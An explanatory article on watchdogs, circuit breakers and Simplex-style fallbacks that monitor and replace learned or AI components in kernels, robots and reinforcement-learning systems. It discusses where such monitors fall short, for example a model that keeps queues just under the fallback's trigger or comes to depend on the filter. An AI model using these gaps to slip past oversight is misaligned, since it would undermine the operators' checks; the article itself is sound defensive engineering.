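# Watchdogs and non-AI fallback modes for AI components in an operating system

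## Watchdogs, circuit breakers and fallbacks in an operating system

An operating system is the software that shares a computer's hardware among the programs running on it. Its privileged core, the kernel, controls the processors, memory and devices. Programmers have traditionally written the kernel's decision rules by hand, but researchers have recently begun to give some of its decisions to AI components. These are parts of the operating system whose decisions come from a trained model, or whose code was generated or selected by one. Because an AI component can go wrong in ways its designers did not foresee, some designs pair it with a watchdog, a mechanism that checks another component and acts when it fails to respond or breaks a stated limit. The fallback is the conventional, non-AI control path that then takes over.

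### Policies, hand-written and learned

Ordinary programs cannot access hardware directly, so they send requests to the kernel, which has to choose among competing requests many times a second. Designers distinguish the policy that makes a choice from the mechanism that carries it out. For example, the scheduler is the part of the kernel responsible for the policy of which task runs next and for how long, and a separate mechanism switches the processor to that task. Other policies determine which data to keep in fast or slow memory, which of several disks serves a read, and how fast a processor runs (a higher speed finishes work sooner but draws more power).

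Most of these policies are heuristics, or hand-written decision rules, and some are old. Linux still schedules its processors with an algorithm first proposed in 1995, according to SIGOPS's *LDOS*, an article from a team of US universities that is building an operating system around learned policies. Such rules rely on assumptions about programs and hardware that can stop being true. *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites cases in which an operating system took up to 500 milliseconds to allocate one large block of memory, or left processor cores idle while tasks were ready to run.

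A learned policy is a decision rule produced by training on data. Researchers have tried using such policies to predict how long a disk request will take, read file data before a program asks for it, control how fast a computer sends data over a network, and place data across memory or disks of different speeds. In *LearnedCache* (2026), a perceptron (a very small neural network) chooses which data to remove from Linux's page cache, the memory that holds recently used file contents. It generalised fairly well to workloads that its developers could reproduce, but each decision took extra time. It remained unclear whether a model trained on one stretch of a real workload would keep performing through the rest of it.

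Researchers have since used language models differently, to write and select policy code. *Polymorph* (Sysman, Liargkovas and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to develop and choose kernel policies, and improved on Linux's default scheduler by a factor of 2.75 across six workloads. The best single fixed policy, loaded through sched_ext (the Linux mechanism for replacing the scheduler while the system runs), achieved a factor of 2.27, so much of the gain was available without adapting the policy.

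### Harm without a crash

A bad policy can do damage while everything appears to work, whereas a stray write to kernel memory tends to crash the machine visibly. A scheduler can assign a real task to a real processor every time and still leave another task waiting indefinitely, which engineers call starvation. A wrong guess about which disk is busy sends a read to the slow one, and the program receives correct data late. A policy that keeps a processor at full speed with little work to do wastes power, and no error appears in any log.

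The *LDOS* article describes a consumer robot whose navigation software ran reliably alone. When an object-detection program started alongside it, the operating system missed the navigation controller's deadlines and the controller failed catastrophically, although the hardware had spare capacity. Learned policies can also perform badly, and Saxena and colleagues give two examples: a network controller whose use of the available bandwidth can drop suddenly and never recover, and a storage-placement model that may do badly when programs write heavily and in random order.

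A system can detect this kind of harm automatically only after someone has stated a limit. Saxena and colleagues suggest that no ready task should starve for more than 100 milliseconds, and that a page fault (a pause while the kernel prepares memory that a program has tried to use) should last no more than 50 milliseconds. Hand-written code breaks such limits too, since page faults in current kernels can take hundreds of milliseconds. Practitioners nonetheless hold learned policies to a stricter standard than hand-written ones, which Saxena and colleagues compare with the way people judge driverless cars.

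### Why kernel developers distrust models

Saxena and colleagues give four reasons for the reluctance, based on their own experience and on conversations with researchers and industry practitioners. The most serious is that a learned policy may make an unsafe decision. Training optimises a statistical score, and it is hard to write a score that accounts for every bad state a system can get into. A model may also receive an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike its training data, and a kernel update can suddenly make that data outdated.

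Another reason is opacity. A developer may be unable to work out why the model made a particular choice, or even to recreate its exact inputs on a busy machine. A hostile program could exploit this by steering the model into decisions that slow down other programs. Overhead is also a reason, since running a model takes time and memory, which can cancel out the gains from better decisions. The last reason is that collecting data may require extensive changes to complicated, critical code. *MorphSched* (2026), a system that generates Linux schedulers, describes similar problems with earlier learning-based methods, which often needed features defined by people in advance and careful control of training cost and stability.

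SIGOPS adds that a person reading a chatbot's answer can often spot and correct a mistake, but nobody reads a scheduler's decisions as it makes them.

Kernel developers' own comments have emphasized different points from the academics' account. In February 2026 Viacheslav Dubeyko proposed a machine-learning library for Linux, with the model running as an ordinary program outside the kernel and advising it. Dubeyko acknowledged at the outset that models rely on floating-point arithmetic, which kernel code does not use directly, and that both training and running a model could slow the system. Song (2026), in the mailing-list thread *Machine Learning (ML) library in Linux kernel*, asked for a concrete case in which such a design had measurably beaten a well-designed hand-written algorithm. Mason (2026), in the same thread, wanted extensive data and a working prototype that improved on the kernel's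 own decisions, and thought that existing BPF facilities would deliver "99%" of what Dubeyko wanted.

Kara (2026), also in that thread, warned that the machine could lock up however good the model's judgement is. When memory runs short, the kernel must write changed data to disk before it can free some. If the file system cannot write that data until an outside program makes a decision, and the program needs memory to make it, the kernel and the program wait for each other.

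Song and Mason were asking for proof of benefit, and Kara was worried about the underlying infrastructure. Adding a watchdog resolves neither concern. But Kara's example shows that any fallback must be able to run without help from the component it replaces and without resources that the failure may have used up.

### What Linux checks before a BPF program runs

A BPF (or eBPF) program is a small program that runs inside the Linux kernel after a part of Linux called the verifier has checked it. *LearnedCache* used a BPF program to put its perceptron into the page cache, and sched_ext schedulers are also BPF programs.

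According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, the check has two steps. The verifier first examines the paths execution could take and rejects a program with unreachable instructions. It then simulates the program one instruction at a time along the possible paths. For every register (a slot in the processor that holds one value), the verifier tracks whether the program has written to it, whether it holds a number or a memory address, and what range of values it could hold. The verifier rejects a program that reads a register before writing to it, uses a plain number as an address, accesses memory outside its own region, or calls a kernel function with the wrong kind of argument. For example, a program that inspects network packets must test that a packet is at least 14 bytes long before reading its 14-byte header, and the verifier accepts the read only on the branch where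 the test succeeds.

The verifier explores at most one million instructions, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*. The current verifier accepts loops, although older passages in the documentation still describe them as forbidden or unsettled. LWN's *BPF loop verification with scalar evolution* explains that the verifier works through a simple loop one iteration at a time until the loop ends, so it can hit the limit and reject a harmless program. Eduard Zingerman presented unfinished work on this problem at the bpfconf developers' workshop in May 2026.

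The verifier checks whether a program can corrupt or hang the kernel, but not whether its decisions are good. For example, a BPF scheduler that always runs the newest task and leaves older ones waiting can pass, because it accesses only valid memory, calls only permitted functions and finishes promptly every time. Detecting this problem requires checking what happens while the scheduler runs.

### The hardware watchdog timer

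The simplest check of that kind is the watchdog timer, a circuit that can reset a computer without any cooperation from the software. Weingel (2002), in *The Linux Watchdog driver API*, describes how Linux uses one. A background program opens a special file, which starts a countdown of, say, 60 seconds. The program then "pings" the timer by writing to the file at regular intervals, perhaps every 10 seconds. The driver, the kernel code that operates the circuit, passes on each ping, and the countdown restarts. If the program dies or the kernel hangs, the pings stop and the circuit resets the machine when the countdown ends. Some timers can send a warning before the reset. With a 60-second timeout and a 10-second "pretimeout", the warning comes at 50 seconds and gives Linux a chance to save a record of what went wrong.

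In the basic arrangement, closing the file switches the timer off, so a background program that crashes may disable the timer meant to catch the crash. Linux has a build option that prevents this by ensuring that no software can stop the timer once it has started.

A ping shows little more than that the pinging program is still running. A learned scheduler could starve half the tasks on a machine while the pings arrive on time. Weingel notes that the program could run a test before each ping, such as checking whether a web server still responds. A similar test could check for starved tasks. But the remedy would still be a reboot, which interrupts all the work on the machine and brings back the same scheduling policy unless someone has changed the configuration.

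### The software circuit breaker

A circuit breaker acts on one component and leaves the rest of the system running. Michael Nygard's *Release It!* (2018; first edition 2007), a book on keeping production software running, popularised the pattern. An unrelated training technique for language models has the same name. Nygard borrowed the term from house wiring. According to the book's "Circuit Breaker" chapter, when homes first had electricity, people plugged in too many appliances, and the wires in the walls could get hot enough to catch fire.

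In software, the breaker is a wrapper around calls to a component that might fail. It has three states, and their names follow the electrical usage, in which a closed circuit is one that carries current. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, gives a worked example in code:

- **Closed.** Calls go through, and the breaker counts failures. In the example a call fails if it takes longer than a hundredth of a second. A success sets the count back to zero, and the fifth failure opens the breaker.
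- **Open.** The breaker returns an error at once and makes no call, so callers do not queue up behind a component that is struggling.
- **Half-open.** A tenth of a second after the last failure, the breaker lets a trial call through. If the call succeeds the breaker closes. If it fails the breaker opens again and the wait restarts.

Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* describes a more cautious recovery. The half-open breaker closes only after a set number of successes in a row, and a single failure reopens it.

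The condition that opens the breaker is its trigger. A low threshold causes false trips, in which the system abandons a component that was working acceptably, while a high one causes missed trips, in which a harmful component stays in control. Designers can refine the trigger by using a failure rate, such as 50%, instead of a simple count, or by setting separate limits for different failures, such as ten timeouts but only three failed connections. For a learned policy, defining a failure is harder than choosing the threshold. A timeout is easy to recognize, but a poor choice of task looks like any other choice until its effects accumulate.

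### Halting, bypassing and replacing

An open breaker returns an error, which the caller has to handle. The 2014 article suggests queuing a credit-card authorisation or showing slightly out-of-date data. A kernel has less freedom, because when tasks are waiting for a processor, it must choose which one runs next. The useful actions for a watchdog therefore depend on what the AI component was doing.

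An operating system can halt an AI component without replacing it. This is enough when the component's work is optional. For example, if a model that reads file data ahead of time stops, programs wait longer for the disk but receive the same data. But halting a scheduler without a replacement would stop the machine.

The kernel can bypass an AI component for a single decision. For example, if a model assigns a task to a processor that does not exist, the kernel discards that answer, uses a heuristic instead, and consults the model again for the next decision. Bypassing suits faults that can be detected from a single output.

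The operating system can also replace the component with a heuristic, which makes all the decisions until some condition is met or a person restores the model. This suits faults that show up only over many decisions, such as a rising error rate. Saxena and colleagues include such a swap in their proposed "guardrails" for learned kernel policies. They observe that it is often easy to do, because most systems with a learned policy keep the old policy alongside it, and most heuristics need so little history that they can start deciding immediately.

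Bypassing bad answers one at a time requires the kernel to check every answer, which adds to the overhead that developers already complain about. Replacing the model can rely on an occasional check, perhaps once a second, but any harm the model is doing continues until the next check.

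## The Simplex architecture: a simple controller guards a complex one

Replacing a learned policy with a heuristic helps only if the heuristic takes over while it can still prevent the harm. Control engineers worked on this timing problem long before kernels contained neural networks, because a vehicle can be beyond recovery while every reading still looks acceptable. Their best-known solution is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha presented in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001).

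A Simplex system has two controllers. The high-performance controller does the job well, but nobody has verified it and the designers do not trust it. The safe controller does the job less well but is simple enough to verify. A third component, the decision logic, monitors the machine's state and chooses which controller's commands take effect, normally the high-performance controller's. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which applies the idea to learned controllers, stresses that the safe controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, even if it lacks the other controller's abilities. For a small delivery robot, stopping might be enough.

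### Checking results instead of programs

Sha's 2001 paper questioned a common belief that building software in several different ways makes it robust, and proposed relying on one simple component instead. Sha later illustrated the idea with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have proved that bubble sort, a slow method, works correctly, but cannot prove the same for a much faster program. They can still use the fast program if they let it rearrange the items in a list without changing, adding or deleting any. When it finishes, a verified routine reads through the list once to check the order. If the fast program takes too long or its list fails the check, bubble sort does the work, so the final answer is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

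Commands to a physical machine are harder to check, since there may be no way to tell whether a given steering command was right. In Sha's solution, the decision logic rejects any command that might make the machine unstable and accepts all others. Mediocre commands get through, but the safe controller can still recover from their effects.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

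Neither controller on the 777 uses machine learning, and early research on Simplex was not about AI either. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a prototype that balanced a rod on a moving cart. It was meant to let developers upload untested control programs while it was running, without the rod falling over. Other prototypes controlled a small diving capsule and an F-16.

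### The recoverable region

Crenshaw gives the example of a car 3 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 3 metres per second. The car is safe now, but in one second it will not be. The decision logic must therefore check whether the safe controller could still prevent a crash if it took over now. The recoverable region is the set of states from which the safe controller can keep the system safe.

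For a car that can only brake, the stopping distance determines the recoverable region. This distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. If Crenshaw's car can slow by 2 metres per second every second, it needs 2.25 metres to stop, so its state is recoverable. At 4 metres per second it would need 4 metres, and the same position would be outside the region. The region depends on the safe controller as well as on the danger, so better brakes would enlarge it.

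Most machines have more than two relevant measurements, and the exact region is usually impossible to calculate. Engineers commonly approximate it with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere centred on the state in which the machine should settle:

x'Px ≤ 1

Here x is a column of measurements, each expressed as a distance from the settled state, and x' is the same list written as a row. P is a table of constants that sets the ellipsoid's size and shape. In the simplest case, with two measurements, the condition becomes (x₁/a)² + (x₂/b)² ≤ 1.

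In an example with invented figures, the safe controller can rescue a balancing rod from a tilt of up to 20 degrees if the rod is momentarily still, or from a speed of up to 100 degrees per second if it is upright. To combine the two measurements, each is divided by its limit and squared, and the rod is inside the recoverable region if the results add up to no more than 1. At 12 degrees and 60 degrees per second, the sum is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, which is inside the region. At 16 degrees and 80 degrees per second, it is 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28, which is outside, although neither measurement has reached its own limit. A watchdog that only checked each measurement against its own limit would miss this.

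To find P, engineers look for a quantity, like energy, that keeps falling while the safe controller is running. This ensures that a state that starts inside the ellipsoid stays inside. They then make the ellipsoid as large as they can without including any state that is unsafe or that the safe controller can't recover from. When linear equations describe the machine, standard optimisation methods can do this efficiently and allow for outside disturbances, according to *Ellipsoidal Set-Theoretic Design of Robust Safety Filters for Constrained Linear Systems* (2025).

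The ellipsoid usually leaves out some recoverable states, which causes false trips. Designers can reduce these by improving the fallback controller. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) presents a method for designing fallback controllers with the largest possible safe region and guaranteed timely recovery.

### When to switch: a worked example

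The decision logic checks the machine at intervals, and the machine keeps moving between checks. The logic therefore switches to the simple controller if the state could leave the recoverable region before the next check.

Suppose an AI component sets a processor's speed, and the chip must stay below 100 °C. The figures are again invented. The AI controller can heat the chip by at most 20 °C per second. The decision logic checks the temperature every 0.1 seconds, and cooling starts 0.2 seconds after a switch.

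During those 0.2 seconds the chip can warm by another 4 °C, so the recoverable region ends at 96 °C. But the decision logic cannot wait for a reading of 96 °C. A chip at 95 °C could reach 97 °C by the next check, which would be too late. The temperature can rise by 2 °C between checks, so the latest safe switching point is 94 °C:

switching point = limit − fastest heating × (time between checks + delay before cooling)

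94 = 100 − 20 × (0.1 + 0.2)

A slower fallback forces an earlier switch:

| Delay before cooling starts | Latest safe switching point |
|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 94 °C |
| 0.5 seconds | 88 °C |
| 1 second | 78 °C |
| 2 seconds | 58 °C |

If the chip normally runs at 60 °C, a two-second delay leaves the AI controller no room to operate. Checking less often also lowers the switching point, which falls to 76 °C with the original 0.2-second delay but only one check per second. A thermometer that might read 2 °C too low lowers it by another 2 °C.

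A better prediction lets the AI controller stay in charge at higher temperatures. If the decision logic can predict that the controller's next command will heat the chip by at most 5 °C per second, it needs to allow only 0.5 °C for the next period instead of 2 °C. It must still allow 4 °C for the cooling delay, so it can leave the AI controller in charge up to 95.5 °C.

### Checking the model as well as the machine

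The calculation depends on the figure of 20 °C per second being accurate. If a new workload can heat the chip at twice that rate, switching at 94 °C no longer protects it.

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes a way to test such assumptions while a system runs. The method starts with a mathematical model that combines the software's decisions with continuous physical change. Engineers then prove statements of the form P → [α]Q, meaning that if P is true at the start, Q is true after every possible run of α. For the chip, α would be the repeated cycle of checking, heating and cooling. P would be the condition that the chip is below 94 °C, and Q the condition that it is below 100 °C.

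Such a proof applies to the model, and the real chip may behave differently. A method called ModelPlex uses the model to generate a monitor that checks whether the real system behaves as the model allows, along with a proof that the monitor is correct. In the chip example, a rise of 3 °C in 0.1 seconds would exceed the model's limit, and the monitor would detect it even at a harmless 70 °C. If the first such rise came at 93 °C, though, there might be too little time left to cool the chip.

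Platzer reports that researchers have used ModelPlex to put a verified "safety sandbox" around reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. They have also extended the method to steer a system back towards safety after it starts behaving in ways the model doesn't describe well.

### When the operating system itself fails

If the decision logic and the safe controller run on the same operating system as the complex controller, one crash can stop all three. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* that errors in the operating system or the processor can make even formally verified safeguards fail when they run as applications.

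Bak and colleagues' System-Level Simplex puts the safe controller on separate hardware. Sha describes a similar plan that uses an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture, so that faults in the operating system cannot affect the safe controller. Bak and colleagues used design tools to check a description of the whole system and generate the hardware code from it. They tested the design by deliberately introducing faults into an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls unless a controller keeps balancing it. The design withstood faults in both the software controller and the operating system. They also applied it to a heart pacemaker and compared its safety guarantees with those of an earlier generation of device.

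The decision logic needs as much care as the safe controller, since a mistake there can leave the wrong controller in charge. Bak (2009), in *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture*, describes a case study that used model checking, an automated search through a system's possible states, to help develop this logic before turning it into hardware code.

Sha lists three properties that designers must verify in any such system. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple component or the switching software. The simple component must run on time. It must work correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed possible. A heuristic in the same kernel as a learned policy is not guaranteed any of these properties, because it shares the policy's memory, locks and processor time.

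Handing control to another piece of hardware adds to the delay in the chip calculation. *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance* reports a prototype that detected a failed unit, started a fallback on a second one and restored the controller's stored values within five milliseconds. Those values came to only 256 bits, whereas a kernel scheduler would have to hand over a record of every task on the machine.

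### A neural controller on Linux

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) used a cheaper form of separation, with two operating systems on one chip. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software, gave each system its own processors and memory. The neural network ran on Linux, which they treated as untrustworthy. The safe controller and the decision logic ran on the other system, the only one that could operate the motors. This protects the fallback from a crash or an intruder in Linux. A fault in the hypervisor or the chip could still affect both systems, a risk that separate hardware is meant to avoid.

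The first machine was a pendulum mounted on a rotating arm. A small neural network trained in simulation kept it upright. The decision logic ran every two milliseconds on a small real-time operating system, one built to finish work by fixed deadlines. It calculated x'Px from the two angles and their speeds, and switched to a conventional controller if the result reached 1 or if Linux had not delivered a fresh command in time.

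Nesti and colleagues made the system wait until x'Px fell below 0.1 before returning control to the neural network, because the two controllers might have alternated rapidly if it had switched back as soon as the value fell below 1. They chose the 0.1 threshold by experiment. In the run they describe, someone pushed the pendulum hard and the neural network drove it towards instability. The conventional controller brought it back close to upright, and the neural network resumed control.

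Calculating x'Px never took more than 0.4 microseconds in 10,000 samples, so this watchdog used very little processor time. The round trip to Linux took up to 3.98 milliseconds, nearly all of the 4 milliseconds that the control cycle allowed.

Nesti and colleagues' decision logic checked only the pendulum's current state, although the theory requires predicting the next state to guarantee that a bad command will not make the pendulum unrecoverable. They skipped the prediction because they were short of time and computing resources, and because their ellipsoid was well inside the true region of recoverable states. To test that margin, they simulated states along the ellipsoid's edge while varying the model's physical constants by 5%, and every simulated state was recoverable. They acknowledge that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

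### Fallbacks without a proof

For the second machine, a wheeled rover, Nesti and colleagues used three zones instead of an ellipsoid, based on the distance to the nearest obstacle as measured by a laser scanner. The safe controller limited the rover to 1.5 metres per second in the outermost zone and 1 metre per second in the middle one. In the innermost zone it stopped the rover, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the neural network could drive again.

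This fallback was unverified. The team set the speed limits by experiment, because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor, and tested the front zones by driving at a wall at about 3 metres per second. The "safe" side also ran Linux, though a stripped-down version without internet access. Its main advantage was simplicity, because it used only the laser's distance measurements and not the camera's images, which depend on lighting and need more interpretation.

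A cardboard box thrown in front of the moving rover triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In another test, the team simulated an attacker who doubled the speed commands from the neural network. The rover began to weave, and the safe controller repeatedly slowed it down, but it finished the course without stopping. The team had kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused too many unnecessary stops in a corridor two metres wide. They relied on the neural network's normal top speed of 1 metre per second to make up for the thinner safety margin.

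A designer can also replace advance verification with a check at each step. Before accepting a command from the AI controller, the decision logic obtains from the fallback a complete plan for bringing the machine to safety from the state the command would produce. If a simulation shows that the plan is safe, the decision logic accepts the command and stores the plan. Otherwise, it rejects the command and carries out the last stored plan, which has already passed the check. Researchers have proved a scheme of this kind safe without using any information about how either controller works, so even a neural network can serve as the fallback. The guarantee still depends on a model that accurately predicts where each plan will lead, and the simulation has to finish within the decision period.

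The AI controller may also repeat its mistake when it regains control if nothing about it has changed. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex, which pairs a neural network with a verified controller in the usual way. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), Neural Simplex also passes some information from the verified controller to the neural network to reduce unnecessary fallbacks. *Synergistic Simplex* extends such cooperation to the software that interprets sensor data.

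In *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework*, Aksjonov and Kyrki (2022) trained a neural network to turn a simulated self-driving car left across oncoming traffic while avoiding triggering the safe controller, a rule-based emergency brake. The learning algorithm penalised the network whenever the brake intervened, and the brake remained in place after training for unfamiliar situations. The car met its safety, efficiency and comfort requirements in simulation, but the scenario involved only one other vehicle.

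### PhyAgentOS: a watchdog that ends the task

All these designs give control to a second controller. But *PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an operating system for robots that handles most failures by stopping. It sits above the software that passes messages between a robot's parts, and is not a kernel. An AI agent divides a request into tasks, called sessions. A separate program then runs each session, often with a neural model choosing the movements.

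During a session, the WatchdogSupervisor component monitors heartbeats, which are regular signals like the pings to a hardware watchdog timer. They come from the program running the session, the service running the neural model, and the software connected to the robot. If a heartbeat is missing or inconsistent, the supervisor applies its timeout procedure, cancels the work in the other components, ends the session in a controlled way, and records which component failed. The system also limits how long a batch of movements remains valid, so that the robot does not continue with an outdated plan.

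A model can output dangerous movement commands while its heartbeats arrive on time, so a component called SafetyGuard checks each command against limits on position, speed and acceleration before the command reaches the robot. SafetyGuard can reject the command, replace it with a halt or, if the configuration allows, reduce it to a permitted value. The robot also has its own joint and motor force limits, collision detection and emergency stop, which remain active even if all the software above them fails.

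No conventional controller takes over the task after a missed heartbeat. The work stops, though the AI agent may later plan another attempt. Stopping is reasonable for a robot arm at a table, which is usually safe when still. It would not work for the pendulum, which would fall, or for a scheduler.

In Liu and colleagues' simulation benchmarks, one model's success rate in 250 attempts at kitchen tasks rose from 17.6% to 26.8% when the system checked failed attempts and let the model try to recover. The benchmarks measured recovery from unsuccessful actions with the same AI model still in charge, so they provide little evidence about whether the watchdog would stop a robot safely after a component had failed.

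### Why a general-purpose kernel is harder

Crenshaw gives three conditions that a problem must meet for Simplex to be useful. It must be possible to separate the essential function from the desirable extras, and to observe whether the system is safe. A model must also predict what the system will do next, within a stated margin of error.

A kernel suits the Simplex architecture in two ways. Its essential requirement, running every task eventually, is separate from the desirable one of running tasks in the best order. It can also measure how long a task has waited far more precisely than a camera can locate a car. An accurate model is harder to build. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between a design-time model and the world in which the system operates. The laws of motion keep that gap fairly small for a pendulum.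 But a general-purpose kernel runs whatever programs its users choose, and no physical law limits how quickly those programs' demands can change.

The method still suits some kernel decisions. A chip takes time to heat up, so the temperature example could apply to a learned policy that controls processor speed. Scheduling shows where the method fails. Saxena and colleagues suggest that no ready task should wait more than 100 milliseconds. The growth of a waiting time is easier to bound than that of a temperature, because it can never exceed one millisecond per millisecond. Suppose the watchdog checks every 10 milliseconds, a switch takes 5, and the fallback scheduler runs waiting tasks in turn for 3 milliseconds each on a single processor. If up to ten other tasks may run before the starved one, the fallback needs as much as 30 milliseconds to reach it. The watchdog must therefore switch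 once a task has waited 55 milliseconds.

With 40 tasks ahead, the fallback could need 120 milliseconds, so no switching point is early enough. The recoverable region has disappeared, although neither scheduler has changed. A program can create those extra tasks between two checks. To restore the guarantee, the kernel would have to limit the number of tasks or reserve processor time in advance. Designers of real-time systems often do this, but a general-purpose system usually accepts whatever work arrives.

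Interactions between components add to the problem. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* describes a distributed version of Simplex, in which each agent has its own safeguard, and notes that designers must then reason about how independent controllers affect one another. The same difficulty would arise in a kernel with separate learned policies for memory, disks and scheduling. Switching the scheduler back to a heuristic might not help if tasks were late because the memory policy had moved their data to slow storage.

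Some safeguards outside physical control provide weaker assurance. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a comparable safeguard for AI agents that change cloud infrastructure, and contrasts it with Simplex-style protection. Its gate strictly enforces the approval procedure, but its judgement of whether a change is good is probabilistic. Similarly, a kernel watchdog with a fixed 100-millisecond limit can reliably switch to a fallback when a task has waited too long, but without a model of the workload it cannot guarantee that the fallback will do any better.

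## Reinforcement learning with a safe policy underneath

A watchdog's job is harder if the model is still learning while it runs. A model trained by reinforcement learning adjusts itself to earn a higher score, called a reward, and has to try some bad actions to learn which ones are bad. Those actions do no damage in a simulator, but on a live system a few of them can create a backlog of work that never clears. Training only in a simulator avoids this danger but leaves the model untrained on workloads that the simulator didn't include.

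Two early designs kept a conventional policy underneath the model. *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) describes one that used the policy only in emergencies. Orca, a 2020 system that controls how fast a computer sends data over a network, ran its conventional policy all the time.

### A load balancer with training wheels

Mao and colleagues tested their idea on a load balancer, a program that sends each request to one of several servers. If an answer is slow, the load balancer can send a copy of the request to another server and use whichever answer comes first. Copies help when the servers are lightly loaded, but under heavy load they add more work than the servers can handle, and the queues grow without limit. A model that has learned to send many copies can therefore bring down the system when traffic rises.

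Ideally, the unsafe region would begin where requests arrive faster than the servers can finish them. The load balancer cannot measure that directly, so Mao and colleagues used the longest queue as a stand-in. They counted the system as unsafe once any server had 100 requests waiting. The fallback then takes over from the model until every queue is empty. It sends each new request to the server with the shortest queue and makes no copies. This is guaranteed to drain the queues eventually if the total load is below the servers' combined capacity.

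Training has to take these interventions into account. An untrained model acts almost at random, so the fallback does better than it does. If interventions cost nothing, the model would learn to fill a queue quickly so that the fallback took over, and it could get stuck in that habit. Mao and colleagues therefore added a penalty. Training minimises the sum, over all steps, of

step cost = time elapsed × (unfinished requests + 500 if the fallback is active)

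Each second under the fallback therefore adds the same penalty as having 500 more requests waiting. Violations that resume after a long stable period suggest that the workload has changed, so the system also makes the model's choices more random for a while to let it explore alternatives.

Mao and colleagues proved that banning unsafe states does not change which policy is best, as long as the best policy would never have entered them. The proof uses an infinite penalty, whereas the experiment used 500, and the proof doesn't show that training will find the best policy. Its condition may also fail in practice, because the limit of 100 is deliberately cautious and the fastest policy might occasionally let a queue exceed it without harm.

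### What the experiment found

For the test, Mao and colleagues simulated ten servers with different speeds. For each request, a neural network with 2,689 parameters (adjustable numbers) chose a server and one of seven waiting times before sending a copy of the request. Without warning, Mao and colleagues first increased the share of small requests, then doubled the arrival rate, and finally shuffled the servers' speeds.

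After each change, the model soon pushed a queue past 100, and the fallback took over. The longest queue stayed below 300, response times stayed below the 100-millisecond target, and the model gradually adapted. In a separate test without the fallback, a new model sent so many copies and chose servers so badly that response times grew without limit within the first 1% of the run.

The baselines were the fallback policy alone and several fixed rules, which waited 5 or 50 milliseconds before sending copies. The adapted model's response times were 9.8% lower than the best fixed rule's under the original workload and 11.5% lower under the doubled load. No baseline reduced its copying as queues grew, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would beat a hand-written rule that adapts.

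Mao and colleagues' safety condition is too weak to support their claim that the model never performs worse than the fallback. A model that kept every queue at 90 requests would never trigger the fallback, even if sending requests to the shortest queue would have been much faster. The condition prevents collapse, but only the ordinary reward trains the model to do better than that.

Later researchers kept the idea of returning to a known safe state but changed the mechanisms around it. One framework for learning on live systems also detects when conditions change and retains what the model learned under earlier ones. In video streaming, a learned policy that performed best under familiar conditions did worse than simple heuristics under unfamiliar ones, so researchers proposed switching to a heuristic when the model's decisions become uncertain.

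### Learning to depend on the fallback

A model trained with a fallback underneath may come to rely on it. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that such a model may perform badly once the filter that corrects its actions is removed, but that this does not matter if the filter stays in place. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) points to cases where the filter cannot stay, for example because it needs heavy computation that is available only during training.

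The penalty in the load balancer discourages this reliance, but it can't teach the model what to do in states where the fallback always acts. Mao and colleagues used a training method that learns only from the model's own actions, so they had to discard the data from when the fallback was in control. As a result, the model is never trained to drain a long queue. If an administrator removed the fallback after a year without incidents, the model would be untrained for the first queue of 150 requests it had to handle.

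According to *Safety Filtering While Training*, other training methods can use the intervention by recording the filter's safe action as if an expert had demonstrated it. A model may also become too cautious because it never experiences some states, according to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), which suggests protecting the model early in training and gradually lifting the protection as its own behaviour becomes safe. There is little reason to lift the protection when the fallback takes as little compute as the shortest-queue rule.

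Keeping a model away from danger can also help it learn. In one simulated task in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unprotected model never learned to avoid an adversary and its reward stayed low, while a protected model could focus on its task. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a filter need not reduce the performance a model can eventually reach, even if training ignores the filter. This result applies to the model and filter together, so it gives no reason to expect the model to behave well without the filter.

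### Orca: a conventional layer that never switches off

A computer sending data must estimate how much the network can carry. Sending too little wastes capacity, while sending too much makes data queue along the route and causes some of it to be lost. The sender controls this with its congestion window, which limits how much unacknowledged data it can have in transit. Cubic, the default algorithm in Linux, treats lost data as the main sign that the window is too large.

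Abbasloo, Yen and Chao (2020), in *Classic Meets Modern*, argued that controllers learned from scratch had high overheads, had trouble converging and performed poorly on unfamiliar networks. Their system, Orca, keeps Cubic, which updates the window as acknowledgments arrive. At longer intervals, a neural network uses recent measurements to modify the window Cubic has calculated, and Cubic continues from the new value. Saxena and colleagues credit this arrangement with preserving Cubic's predictable behaviour and convergence while keeping overhead low.

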